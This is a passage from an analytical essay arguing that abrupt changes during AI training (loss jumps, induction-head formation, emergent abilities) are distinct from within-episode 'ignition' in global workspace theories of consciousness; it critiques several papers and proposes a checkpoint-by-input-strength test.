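A training curve can jump suddenly even when the weights change gradually. Suppose a researcher gives the same input, 2.5, to every checkpoint of a unit whose $w$ is growing slowly, and the unit starts from rest each time. Its activity settles at 0.19 when $w = 5.5$ and at 0.95 when $w = 5.7$. The graph across checkpoints jumps because the threshold has dropped below the test input.

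Something similar may happen in real training. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, studied recurrent networks, whose activity at one time step feeds into the next. They proved that in one class of these networks, certain bifurcations make the slope of the loss tend towards infinity or zero. Such bifurcations could explain the sudden jumps in loss that researchers see when training recurrent networks. They also found that one training technique avoids certain types of bifurcation completely, so whether a run passes through them depends partly on the training method.

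A jump in a training curve can therefore be a by-product of threshold behaviour within episodes. This is the best case for treating such a jump as evidence of threshold behaviour, but the same curve can arise without any threshold. For example, a unit with no feedback might have activity $\sigma(gs - 5)$, where $s$ is the input and training suddenly raises the input weight $g$ from 1 to 3. At an input of 2.5, its activity rises from 0.08 to 0.92, even though it has only one stable state for each input, both before and after the change. A graph of activity across checkpoints at that input would not distinguish this unit from the one that ignites. The two units differ in how they respond when the weights are fixed and the input changes.

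Two events can also be different even when the same equation describes them. Under simple assumptions, a cup of coffee loses its excess heat and a capacitor loses its charge along the same exponential curve, but the coffee's cooling rate can't be used to work out how fast the capacitor discharges. Researchers can use the shared equation to decide what to measure in each system, but they still have to measure both.

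### Models that change their weights during use

The premises rest on the assumption that weights stay fixed while a model is in use. *Transmuting prompts into weights* belongs to a line of work that treats a prompt's effect as equivalent to a weight update, which might seem to undermine this assumption.

A single layer is enough to see what the equivalence amounts to. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and that the prompt, by way of attention, adds $\delta$ to the input. The output is $W(x + \delta)$. The same output would result from leaving the input alone and changing the weights, since

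$$W(x+\delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,x, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

But $\Delta W$ depends on both the prompt and the current $x$, so it is different for every token, and without the prompt it is zero. The stored matrix is $W$ throughout, and a new conversation would start from the same weights. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) is a recent example of this kind of equivalence, which gives a second description of what the activations do.

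A harder case is a model that actually overwrites its weights as it reads, for example by taking a small training step after every sentence. An episode can no longer be defined as the processing of an input by a system with fixed weights, because the weights change during the processing.

The one-unit model suggests how to handle this. An input of 2.1 ignites the unit at $w = 8$ even if nothing else changes, so any upward drift in $w$ in the meantime is incidental. An input of 2.0 leaves activity at 0.10 as long as $w$ stays at 8. But if learning raises $w$ past about 8.46 while the input is still on, it triggers a jump by lowering the threshold below 2.0, and feedback then drives activity up to nearly 1.

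To tell these apart, a researcher could restore the weights to their values at the start of the input, hold them there, and present the input again. The jump would recur with an input of 2.1 but not with an input of 2.0. The jump at 2.0 is partly learning and partly access, and it seems arbitrary to call it only one of them.

So the premise about ignition should require only that the weights change little in the time that activity takes to settle. Most cases are clear by that standard. Language models that developers train and then release have fixed weights during use, and Dehaene and Naccache point out that a conversation doesn't change Claude's long-term connections. If a future system changed its weights as quickly as its activations, the distinction would no longer hold, because the "weights" would be part of the momentary state.

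### A map that forms within a prompt

The opposite difficulty is that some abrupt changes look like learning but happen with the weights fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, always stepping to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and gave the resulting list of words to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They did not give the model the grid itself, but to continue the list correctly, it had to name a neighbour of the last word.

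Park and colleagues measured the total probability that the model gave to valid neighbours. They also measured how closely its internal representations matched the grid. If $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$ over recent tokens, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs, the measure is

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2.$$

This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, is low when the model represents neighbouring words similarly. It fell as the list grew longer. When Park and colleagues projected the activations onto two dimensions, the words formed a grid. Accuracy improved slowly at first, then much faster beyond a certain list length. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise faster.

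Park and colleagues compare this change to the emergent abilities that appear as models get larger. But like ignition, it happens within one episode. The activations reorganise while the weights stay the same, and the effect ends with the prompt. The premises can't exclude it, so whether it is ignition depends on how the change behaves.

The curve bends, whereas ignition would make it jump. Park and colleagues compare the change to a second-order transition, but the one-unit model jumps from one stable state to another. An average over many walks could hide jumps in individual ones, so the shape of the curve doesn't show whether ignition occurs.

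The input also changes along the way, because each extra word brings new information about the map, whereas in ignition the activity from a stimulus of fixed strength can run away by itself after a delay. The bend also comes later in larger grids. Park and colleagues suggest a comparison with percolation, in which links are added at random between points until most of the points suddenly belong to one connected piece. If the comparison is right, some of the abruptness comes from the list of words itself. Park and colleagues call the analogy loose, because their grids were small and a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

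Another experiment is evidence against competition for a workspace. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order. The model's two main dimensions of variation still showed the usual order, and the next two showed the scrambled ring. With enough text, the model answered according to the scrambled order. Both arrangements were present together, whereas content that ignites is supposed to exclude competing content.

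It is also doubtful that the model uses the map. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduces the result and offers a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words follow each other in the list, so a model can give valid answers just by repeating what came after the same word earlier, which is what induction heads do. Accuracy normally reached about 0.90 after a thousand tokens. Removing the four strongest induction heads lowered it to about 0.60, and removing the two strongest previous-token heads lowered it even more. Removing 32 random heads only lowered it to about 0.85.

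The grid may then be a side effect of previous-token heads, which mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, always a neighbour on the grid. Mixing each of 16 random vectors just once with the average of its neighbours was enough to produce a grid. Removing 32 induction heads from the language model damaged its accuracy but left the grid in place, while removing 32 previous-token heads disrupted both.

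This account has gaps. Previous-token heads work from the first words of the list, so mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears late. Park and colleagues found that simple memorisation of earlier words didn't reproduce the accuracy curve, and that altering activations along the grid's main dimensions affected the model's answers. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) suggests that models make poor use of such maps, and giving them 1,500 tokens of context didn't help. Content in a global workspace should be available for many uses, so on present evidence the map is an abrupt reorganisation within an episode but probably isn't ignition.

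### Sudden recognition of a degraded picture

In some human experiences, learning and access seem to happen together. One example is seeing a Mooney image, a photograph reduced to patches of pure black and white. At first most people see only blotches, and then they suddenly see a dog or a snail. *Stochastic Process Underlying Emergent Recognition of Visual Objects Hidden in Degraded Images* (Murata, Hamada and colleagues, 2014) describes how this happens without any hint, after seconds to tens of seconds of looking.

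According to *Mooney face stimuli for visual perception research*, someone who has once seen the face in a Mooney image finds it difficult not to see it from then on. The ignition still ends when the person turns to something else and stops perceiving the face. They remain ready to see it again, and this readiness depends on a lasting change in the brain.

An experimenter can separate learning from ignition by showing people the answer. A Mooney image, a degraded black-and-white version of a photograph, often stays unrecognisable through many presentations. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior* reports that people recognise it without effort once they have seen the original photograph, and that the effect lasts for days, months or even a lifetime. In *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception*,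 19 people saw each of 33 Mooney images six times before seeing the original and six times after.

Comparing the earlier six presentations with the later six is like comparing two checkpoints on the same input, because the picture is the same but the viewer has learned. Recognition in any one of the later presentations is an event within an episode. In the one-unit model, raising $w$ from 8 to 8.5 is enough for an input of 2.0 to ignite the unit. Seeing the photograph could have a similar effect to raising $w$, or it could make the picture a stronger input. Either way, the viewer would still have to look at the picture for ignition to occur.

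Researchers are beginning to locate the lasting change. *Neural and Computational Mechanisms Underlying One-shot Perceptual Learning in Humans* combines behavioural tests, brain imaging and recordings from inside the skull, and identifies the high-level visual cortex as the most likely site. NYU Langone Health, where the work took place, describes this region as where the brain draws on stored images. The imaging evidence needs some care because the photograph has to come between the two sets of presentations, so experimenters can't fully randomise the order. *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning* warns that noise with a pattern in time can then imitate the signs of learning.

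When a viewer recognizes a picture without a hint, the effects of brain activity and learning are harder to separate. The viewer's connections may change during half a minute of looking, and nobody can hold a brain's connections fixed and run the half-minute again. A chance fluctuation might push activity over an existing threshold, or slow learning might have lowered the threshold until the activity evoked by the picture could cross it. From outside, both would look like a long wait followed by sudden recognition.

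Access can also influence learning. In *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025) scanned 31 people as they tried to identify 120 Mooney images. After each answer, participants rated how sudden, pleasant and certain it had felt, and the researchers added up the ratings to measure insight. The median time to a correct answer was 3.5 seconds. When insight was stronger, the pattern of activity in two parts of the visual cortex changed more between the first half-second and the moment of solution.

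Five days later, the odds of remembering a solution were about twice as high if it had come with strong insight as with weak insight. People also reached the high-insight solutions faster, but the relationship held when Becker and colleagues controlled for solution time. This is a correlation, and some pictures may be both more likely to produce insight and easier to remember. If the connection is causal, a sudden event lasting seconds contributed to a change in the brain that lasted days.

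Participants also recognised some pictures that they could not name later. After adjusting for guessing, Becker and colleagues found that participants correctly identified 43% of the pictures in the scanner. Five days later, they could name only about two thirds of those, or 29% of all the pictures. They may have kept a weaker trace of the rest, but not enough to recall the names.

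## Where discussions of machine consciousness run the two together

Writers on machine consciousness can blur the difference between learning and access in three ways:

1. They use a shared word. A workspace "emerges" in training and a content "emerges" into awareness, or both changes are phase transitions.
2. They treat a jump as evidence. A sudden change during training, or between model sizes, becomes a reason to think that a model has ignition or is conscious.
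3. They predict training from a theory of access. A theory about what happens to one stimulus becomes a source of predictions about when, or how abruptly, a network will learn.

Using the same word for both phenomena is usually harmless. But arguing from a jump, or predicting one, is a mistake without a further premise that connects changes in the weights to what happens during a single run.

### One term, several changes

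Wei and colleagues call the appearance of an ability at a certain model size a phase transition, meaning "a dramatic change in overall behavior". Dehaene and Changeux use the same term for ignition. Wei and colleagues are writing about test scores and draw no conclusion about access, but the shared term could lead a reader to take the two for one phenomenon. Kendiukhov suggests that "emergent abilities can be understood as phase transitions that occur during training", which connects two kinds of change in the weights but does not involve ignition.

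Dehaene and Naccache also keep learning and access apart, and use "ignition" for what happens when "a stimulus crosses the threshold into awareness".

Consciousness science also uses "phase transition" in a third sense. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), a thesis on the physics of neural activity, cites work that links consciousness to brains whose dynamics stay close to a phase transition. It suggests that this closeness could be necessary for consciousness, "although definitely not sufficient". Being near a transition is an ongoing state of the brain, during which many stimuli could ignite or fail to ignite, so it is neither a learning event nor an ignition event.

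### A measure called the Ignition Index

The clearest case of a theory of access turning into a prediction about training comes from Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, which tries to measure ignition in twelve language models. The method relies on probes. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Rahbar trained a separate probe at every layer, plotted its accuracy against the layer, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

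$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $\ell_0$ is the midpoint of the rise, and $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest accuracies. The steepness $\beta$ is the Ignition Index. Accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of its range over $4.39/\beta$ layers, so the climb takes more than four layers when the index is 1 and less than half a layer when it is 10.

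Rahbar repeated this for seven language tasks and six levels of signal strength $s$. To weaken the signal, the software replaced each content token with a blank at probability $1-s$, so the sentence is intact at $s=1$ and has no content left at $s=0$.

As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels so the probes had no real pattern to find. The average index fell from 113.1 to 11.8, which is fair evidence that the index responds to linguistic structure. The index averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a type of model that processes text without attention. Rahbar attributes the gap to attention, which can send information from any position in the text to any other, much as a workspace broadcasts it.

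### Does steepness across layers measure a threshold?

In the masked-digit experiment by Del Cul and colleagues, the horizontal axis was the interval before the mask, which set the stimulus strength. Rahbar starts from a logistic curve of that kind, in which the probability of ignition depends on stimulus strength $s$, then substitutes layer depth for $s$. The formula keeps the same form, but the control parameter has changed from stimulus strength to processing depth.

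A steep change across layers doesn't imply a steep change with input strength. Rahbar's probes read the activations at the last token of a sentence. Suppose the clue to a sentence's grammaticality sits on an early word, and an attention head in layer 9 copies it to the last position. Probe accuracy then jumps at layer 9, and the index is very high. But if the copied signal grows gradually with the strength of the clue, there is no threshold in strength anywhere.

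A system with a threshold can also be classed as graded. The one-unit workspace has a threshold, but just above it activity takes about six time constants to rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If each layer of a very deep network corresponded to a quarter of a time constant, that rise would take 24 layers. Its index would be about 0.12, which is graded build-up on Rahbar's scale.

Probe accuracy is also an average over many sentences, so it can hide two separate groups, as an average brain response can. Rahbar concedes part of this, saying that the results show "structural ignition analogs, not temporal ignition" and that the index does not measure consciousness.

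The results for signal strength make the analogy look even weaker. Rahbar predicted that the index would rise with $s$, because stronger stimuli should cross the threshold more decisively. The logistic curve doesn't imply this, since its $\beta$ is the same at every strength. The prediction makes more sense if layers stand in for time, because a strong input ignites the one-unit workspace much faster than an input just above threshold. In that case the prediction was a reasonable test, and it failed. Several models, including the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, had their highest index at strengths between 0 and 0.4.

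A high index at zero strength is especially hard to explain as ignition, because a sentence with no content left has nothing to ignite. Rahbar suggests that when the signal is weak, the information either arrives in a single layer or doesn't arrive at all, which inflates the index.

Some of the highest values result from failures of the curve fitting. When accuracy jumps in one step, the best-fitting $\beta$ grows without limit, so Rahbar capped it at 300. Of 504 fits, 116 (23%) hit the cap, mostly at strengths of 0.2 or less, where accuracy was close to chance. It is unclear why these near-chance curves hit the cap so often when shuffled labels produced an index of exactly zero in six of the models.

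Removing the capped fits raised the ratio between transformers and Mamba from 1.89 to 2.12, so the difference between architectures doesn't depend on them, but the size of the scores does. By Rahbar's counts, 94 of the standard transformers' 378 fits were at the cap, and they made up more than half of the total score. If the cap had been 1,000 and the same fits had reached it, the transformers' average would have been about 300 instead of 130.

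### The prediction about induction heads

Rahbar lists four hypotheses derived from the requirements of workspace theory. The fourth is that, during training, the index "undergoes a discontinuous increase at the step where induction heads form" and then keeps rising.

It is hard to see how this could follow from workspace theory. The theory describes what happens to a stimulus in a brain that already has the right connections, and does not cover batch sizes, learning rates or the order in which a transformer's circuits form. The derivation would need the premise that induction heads supply something ignition depends on. One could try to defend this premise, since these heads carry information from one part of a text to another. But ignition also involves feedback and competition between contents, and an induction head by itself provides no feedback.

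Rahbar reasons that the formation of induction heads is the best-documented abrupt change in training, and so "should produce a measurable increase in ignition sharpness". This argument relies on the abruptness of a learning event where it needs a mechanism linking that event to ignition.

Workspace theory might support a weaker prediction about order. If ignition depends on certain long-range connections, training has to build them before ignition can occur. The theory would then rule out some sequences, but it wouldn't predict at which training step anything happens or whether it happens suddenly.

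Recording a within-episode quantity at successive checkpoints is a sound way to find out when training creates a capacity. Rahbar measured the index at each checkpoint rather than inferring it from the jump in induction heads, and openly reported that most of the hypotheses failed. The problems are where the prediction came from and which quantity Rahbar chose.

### What happened at step 256

Rahbar tested the hypothesis on two Pythia models at 19 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. For the 410-million-parameter model, an algorithm that searches for shifts in an average placed a changepoint at step 256. The index averaged 39.57 before that step and 66.02 from then on. Induction heads form much later, at around step 2,000 by Rahbar's estimate and around step 1,000 in the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt examined.

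The algorithm found no changepoint for the model with 1.4 billion parameters. The index fluctuated widely early in training, reaching about 291, then stayed near zero from step 4,000 onwards. Rahbar calls the hypothesis partially confirmed for the smaller model. That seems generous, because the jump came at the wrong time and no steady increase followed it.

The smaller model's index may not have made a lasting jump. It rose sharply to nearly 300 at step 1,000, which Rahbar regards as a likely artefact of the fitting. The average of 66.02 covers ten checkpoints, including that one. The other nine average about 40, the same as before the changepoint.

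The index was roughly 40–55 over the first 128 steps, when the weights were still close to random, and only about 10–30 for most of training after step 4,000. If the index measured ignition, a nearly untrained network would ignite more sharply than a trained one.

Another difficulty is that probes can only read whole layers. By Rahbar's definition, an index of 39.57 means that accuracy climbs within 0.11 of a layer, and 66.02 means within 0.07, so probes can't tell the two apart. If the fits instead measured depth from 0 to 1, as the graphs do, the climbs would span 2.7 and 1.6 layers in this 24-layer model, a difference probes could detect.

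The checkpoint values are also hard to reconcile with Rahbar's main experiment, where the finished versions of the same two models scored 173 and 176. The checkpoint runs used only 200 sentences per task. If that explains the gap, the index depends heavily on sample size, and a modest shift at step 256 means little.

### A workspace that switches on with size

A looser idea is that a workspace "switches on" once a model has tens of billions of parameters. This seems to be more an intuition than a worked-out argument, and similar ideas came before it. *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* (2006) describes the belief that "self-awareness should arise after machine complexity has crossed a critical threshold". It rejects the belief, arguing that machines only follow instructions, so adding connections could hardly make them self-aware. That argument is too hasty, since some tasks do require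 a minimum number of layers.

The claim is about which models have a workspace, although "switches on" sounds like ignition. A model that had a workspace would have it even in conversations where ignition never occurred.

Workspace theory gives no reason to expect a threshold at tens of billions of parameters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, mention attempts since the 1990s to build a global workspace into software. One was CMattie, a simple program that scheduled seminars by reading and sending messages. It is debatable whether such programs implemented the theory, but the doubts are not about their size.

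Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if workspace theory is right, language agents (systems built around a language model) might easily be made conscious, if they aren't already. They reach this conclusion by asking how information enters a shared space, what happens to it there and which other parts of the system receive it. They describe ignition as "a specific hypothesis about how uptake is achieved", which correctly places it within an episode. Their argument doesn't depend on scale or on any sudden gain in ability, though one can reject their criteria as too permissive.

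*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) assesses models such as GPT and Claude against six markers, including a limited shared state, a process that selects what enters it, and persistence of the selected content. For GPT's base model it finds partial evidence of a shared state, weak evidence of a capacity limit and no persistence beyond the current episode. The ratings improve when tools and memory are added around the model. On these criteria, an engineer could bring a system closer to having a workspace without changing the model's weights, and the change would not appear on a plot against training or model size.

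Rahbar's index doesn't show a workspace appearing as models get larger either. Among the Pythia models, the index rises from 60 at 70 million parameters to 173 at 410 million, barely changes at 1.4 billion, and falls to 158 at 6.9 billion. This is weak evidence given the problems with the index, and none of the twelve models had more than about 9 billion parameters.

### Consciousness as a phase of training

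Ouyang (2025), in *Consciousness as a Jamming Phase*, goes much further than using the same word for both phenomena. Jamming happens when loose grains are packed so densely that they lock together into a solid. Ouyang treats a language model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) as the grains. In this account, more training computation, more parameters, more data and less noise all push the model towards jamming. Training is supposed to take it "from a non-generalizing 'fluid' phase into the conscious 'jammed' phase".

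Ouyang draws on scaling laws and on work that describes grokking as a phase transition. Ouyang writes that the transition marks "the emergence of generalized intelligence, i.e., consciousness", but gives no argument for equating the two. A small network that has learned to add modulo 113 generalises almost perfectly, and few people would call it conscious for that reason.

The embeddings are a poor place to look for conscious access because they are weights. Any correlations they have are the same for every input and remain when the model is stored unused on a disk. Ouyang's account therefore can't distinguish content the model has access to from content it doesn't, which is the difference ignition is meant to explain.

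The comparison with scaling laws also has a mathematical problem. Near jamming, quantities depend on the distance from a critical density $\phi_c$. For example, the number of extra contacts between grains grows as $(\phi-\phi_c)^{1/2}$. The simple scaling law used earlier, $\ell(N) = (c/N)^a$, has no critical size. Doubling the number of parameters $N$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, $2^{-a}$, whether the model is small or large, so the curve does not indicate a threshold at which consciousness might begin. Ouyang describes the connection as qualitative and leaves the exact mapping to future work.

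### From one act of remembering to many models

*Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model* (Li and Li, 2024) comes closer to mixing a threshold within an episode with a threshold in model size, though it does so openly. It starts from the psychologist Endel Tulving's model of memory, in which a person remembers something by combining a stored trace of the event with other information available at retrieval. Within a single act of remembering, the item feels familiar if this combination passes a lower threshold, and the person can name it if the combination passes a higher one.

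Li and Li then match the trace to a language model's prompt, and the retrieval information to the knowledge stored in its weights. They relabel Tulving's diagram, with the length and quality of the prompt on one axis and model size, training data and training time on the other. As a model moves up the second axis with the prompt held fixed, it crosses the thresholds, and the resulting curve is flat and then rises, like the published graphs of emergent abilities.

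Suppose that an ability appears when $xy > c$, where $x$ is the information in the prompt, $y$ is the knowledge in the weights, and $c$ is a threshold. A large model needs only a short prompt to pass the threshold, which is how Li and Li explain learning from a few examples. A small model could also pass it if the prompt were long enough. Li and Li therefore expect new abilities in fairly small models with very long contexts, and write that "one plausible candidate among them is consciousness".

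This supplies the kind of connecting premise that Rahbar's prediction lacks, but it is also the weakest part of the argument. Graphs of emergent abilities compare models of different sizes, so they show only what happens as $y$ increases. If the true rule were that $xy$ must exceed $c$ and $y$ must also exceed some minimum, the graphs could look the same, but no prompt, however long, would make up for a model being too small. The retrieval problem that needs a minimum number of layers seems to follow this kind of rule.

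Li and Li acknowledge that no ability had yet appeared from a longer context alone, but point out that most models at the time could read only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Their other reasons are that children become self-aware at around two, as their memory develops, and that many animals are conscious without being very intelligent. Neither reason is much evidence for a sudden onset. Their idea of consciousness is also closer to self-awareness, the ability to re-experience one's own past, than to conscious access. They mention workspace theory but set it aside because they think it doesn't solve the hard problem of explaining felt experience.

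### Simulated transitions

Two other works address when workspace properties appear in training, but neither measures any model. A dissertation by Pokorny follows 39 indicators, drawn from five theories of consciousness, across the training of 16 language models. It reports a phase transition in 69.2% of the indicators, with those for workspace theory developing earliest. The indicator scores came from simulations calibrated to published training dynamics, so any abrupt changes in those dynamics would probably lead to some in the simulations as well.

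Pokorny also reads the order of development as "mirroring theoretical dependencies among consciousness theories". This comes close to using theories of access to predict training, but a dependency between two processes in a working mind doesn't determine which one a network learns first. The indicators for different theories were correlated above 0.93, which might only be because they came from the same simulation. Pokorny lists the reliance on simulated scores as a limitation.

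*Consciousness Without Training*, a blog post, asks whether GPT-2 has a workspace before training or whether one is "emergent". It proposes three measures, such as how widely each layer spreads its attention, and concludes that training "sharpens workspace signatures but doesn't create them from scratch". The post's numbers are, by its own account, educated guesses, yet it describes its favoured hypothesis as strongly supported. None of the measures involves a threshold for a particular content, so the post is about a learned or built-in structure and provides little evidence for or against ignition. Anyone who carries out the experiment would also need to account for Rahbar's high scores near step 0, which show that a supposed sign of a workspace can appear in a network that has learned almost nothing.

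The forum post *Predictive Processing* deliberately places consciousness in training. It starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects its predictions. It argues that if today's language models were conscious, "they would only be conscious via training", and then asks "when exactly would consciousness emerge?" Its claim that training is the process that matters doesn't rest on any sudden improvement. The claim can be challenged, because a brain can correct a prediction through its momentary activity as well as through lasting changes in its connections.

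### Few clear cases

| Classification | Works |
|---|---|
| Predicts training from a theory of access | Rahbar |
| Comes close to such a prediction, using simulated data | Pokorny |
| Moves from training or model size to consciousness, without ignition | Ouyang; Li and Li |
| Shares a word only | Wei and colleagues; Kendiukhov; Dehaene and Naccache; *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks*; *Consciousness Without Training* |
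| Keeps the questions apart, or makes a different claim | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini; *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*; *Predictive Processing*; *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* |

None of these thirteen works makes the plainest form of the mistake, which is to argue that a model has ignition because it grokked or formed induction heads. Only Rahbar clearly derives the timing of a training jump from workspace theory. Ouyang and Li and Li draw conclusions about consciousness from training or model size, but neither argument depends on ignition.

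The thirteen are not a random sample, so they can't give a rate for the whole literature. They suggest that outright confusion of ignition with abrupt learning is uncommon in published arguments. A missing premise is more common, and easier to overlook when the same words describe both kinds of change.

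## How to test a trained model for ignition

To test a model for ignition, a researcher has to hold its weights fixed and vary the input. The vowel experiment by Sergent and colleagues provides a template, with one checkpoint in place of the listener:

1. Load a checkpoint and leave its weights alone.
2. Choose a content, such as a picture of a bicycle, and prepare versions of it that range from undetectable to obvious.
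3. Give the model each version in a separate episode and record how strongly the content is present in its workspace. Record the response of earlier layers for comparison.
4. At each strength, look at the distribution of single episodes as well as their average.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with the same inputs at other checkpoints.

The first four steps test whether one checkpoint has a threshold. The fifth finds out when in training the threshold arose.

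### A grid of checkpoints and strengths

The one-unit workspace shows what the results might look like. Suppose training raises the unit's feedback weight $w$ from 3 to 5, then to 8, and the researcher saves a checkpoint at each value. Each cell gives the activity the unit settles at when it starts from rest.

| Checkpoint | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 2.5 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
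| Early ($w = 3$) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Middle ($w = 5$) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Late ($w = 8$) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each column shows how training has changed the response to one input. At an input of 2.5, activity rises from 0.14 to 1.00 between the middle and late checkpoints. This jump isn't evidence of a threshold, just as it wasn't for the unit with a growing input weight and no feedback.

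Each row shows how one checkpoint responds as the input gets stronger, so a threshold would appear within a row, but five inputs are too few to find it. Activity rises by 0.60 between inputs of 3 and 4 at the early checkpoint, and by 0.80 between inputs of 2.5 and 3 at the middle one, so both rows seem to jump. Testing more closely spaced inputs reveals the difference. The unit at the early checkpoint settles at 0.50 for an input of 3.5, and other inputs would make it settle at any level in between. The unit at the middle checkpoint, starting from rest, does not settle between 0.28 and 0.89 for any input.

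A researcher can find when the unit became capable of ignition by comparing whole rows. Here the unit gains a threshold when $w$ passes 4, between the early and middle checkpoints. The values in the column for an input of 2.5 jump only when $w$ reaches about 5.6, so a researcher who tested every checkpoint with only that input would date the change too late.

With a real model, each cell of the grid would hold a histogram of many episodes. To show that the capacity arose abruptly, the researcher would need closely spaced checkpoints and several training runs, since different random seeds alone can split trained models into two groups. The grid should also include an untrained network as a control, because nearly untrained networks scored surprisingly high on Rahbar's Ignition Index.

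### Measuring what is in the workspace

The best-developed candidate for a workspace measure comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's last layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones:

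$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average is over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's output step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A high score means the model is poised to output that token, even if it never does. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of the directions that correspond to tokens.

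One experiment shows why this is a reasonable measure of access. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when it continued the text. The J-space content controlled what the model reported, while routine prediction relied on information elsewhere.

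The J-space carries readable content from about layer 38, a third of the way through the model, to about layer 92, shortly before the output. So earlier layers can serve as the comparison in step 3, although Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that those layers hold similar content in a form the lens can't read.

The choice of metric matters as much here as it did for emergent abilities. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and all but one have equal scores. If the remaining token's lead over the others rises steadily from 9 to 14, its probability goes from 0.07 to 0.92. Counting how often the token reaches the top 25 could also make a steady rise look like a jump, so it is safer to measure the raw score.

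A researcher would also have to recompute the lens for every checkpoint, because $J_\ell$ depends on the weights. Scores of the same size may then mean different things in different rows of the grid, so the researcher should compare the shape of the response across rows.

### Blending two countries

Gurnee and colleagues came close to the first four steps in an experiment with ambiguous words. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two country names. They made the blend by mixing the embeddings of countries A and B in varying proportions:

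$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. For each combination, they moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation $h_\alpha$ at the blended word in every layer. Its position on the line between the two pure activations can be written as

$$\text{share} = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A.

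In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. The change in $\alpha$ needed to raise the share from 10% to 90% shrank steeply between layers 21 and 42. The J-space part of the activation sharpened somewhat sooner than the rest.

For each pair of countries, Gurnee and colleagues then set $\alpha$ to the value that was most ambiguous on average. In early layers the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space shares had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while many of the shares for the rest of the activation were still in between.

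This is good evidence that the model commits to one interpretation at about the depth where the J-space begins to carry readable content. The first measurement of the share didn't use the lens, so the match in depth isn't a by-product of the lens.

However, this experiment tests which of two contents wins, while the masked-digit experiment tested whether a content entered at all. Every blend combines two clear country names, and by layer 38 one of them ranks high in the J-space even when the blend is most ambiguous. Blending one country with a neutral token would be closer to showing a faint digit, because the weakest blends might leave no country in the J-space.

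Blended embeddings also don't occur in ordinary text. The middle layers may pull such an unfamiliar input towards the nearest familiar word, which would produce a sharp switch without any competition for a workspace.

Descriptions of the result vary in strength. Gurnee and colleagues say in their introduction that it is unclear whether competition for the J-space mirrors ignition in the brain, but elsewhere they refer to "the ignition dynamics" of the same experiment. In a note added to their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe a quick transition to "an all-or-none representation". That phrase fits the graphs, but on its own it could suggest that the model has two stable states, which the experiment doesn't establish.

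### The test that Dehaene and Naccache propose

Dehaene and Naccache think ignition in the J-space has not yet been fully demonstrated. To test for it, they suggest showing the same picture at different levels of contrast to a model that can process images. If the workspace has a threshold, the picture's content should appear suddenly in the J-space at some level of contrast, while the response in earlier layers rises steadily as contrast increases.

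This would fix the main weakness of the country experiment, because a faint picture can fail to enter the workspace without losing to another picture. The test requires the response in earlier layers to rise steadily. If it jumped at the same contrast as the J-space response, the J-space might only be passing on a jump that happened while the model was processing the image.

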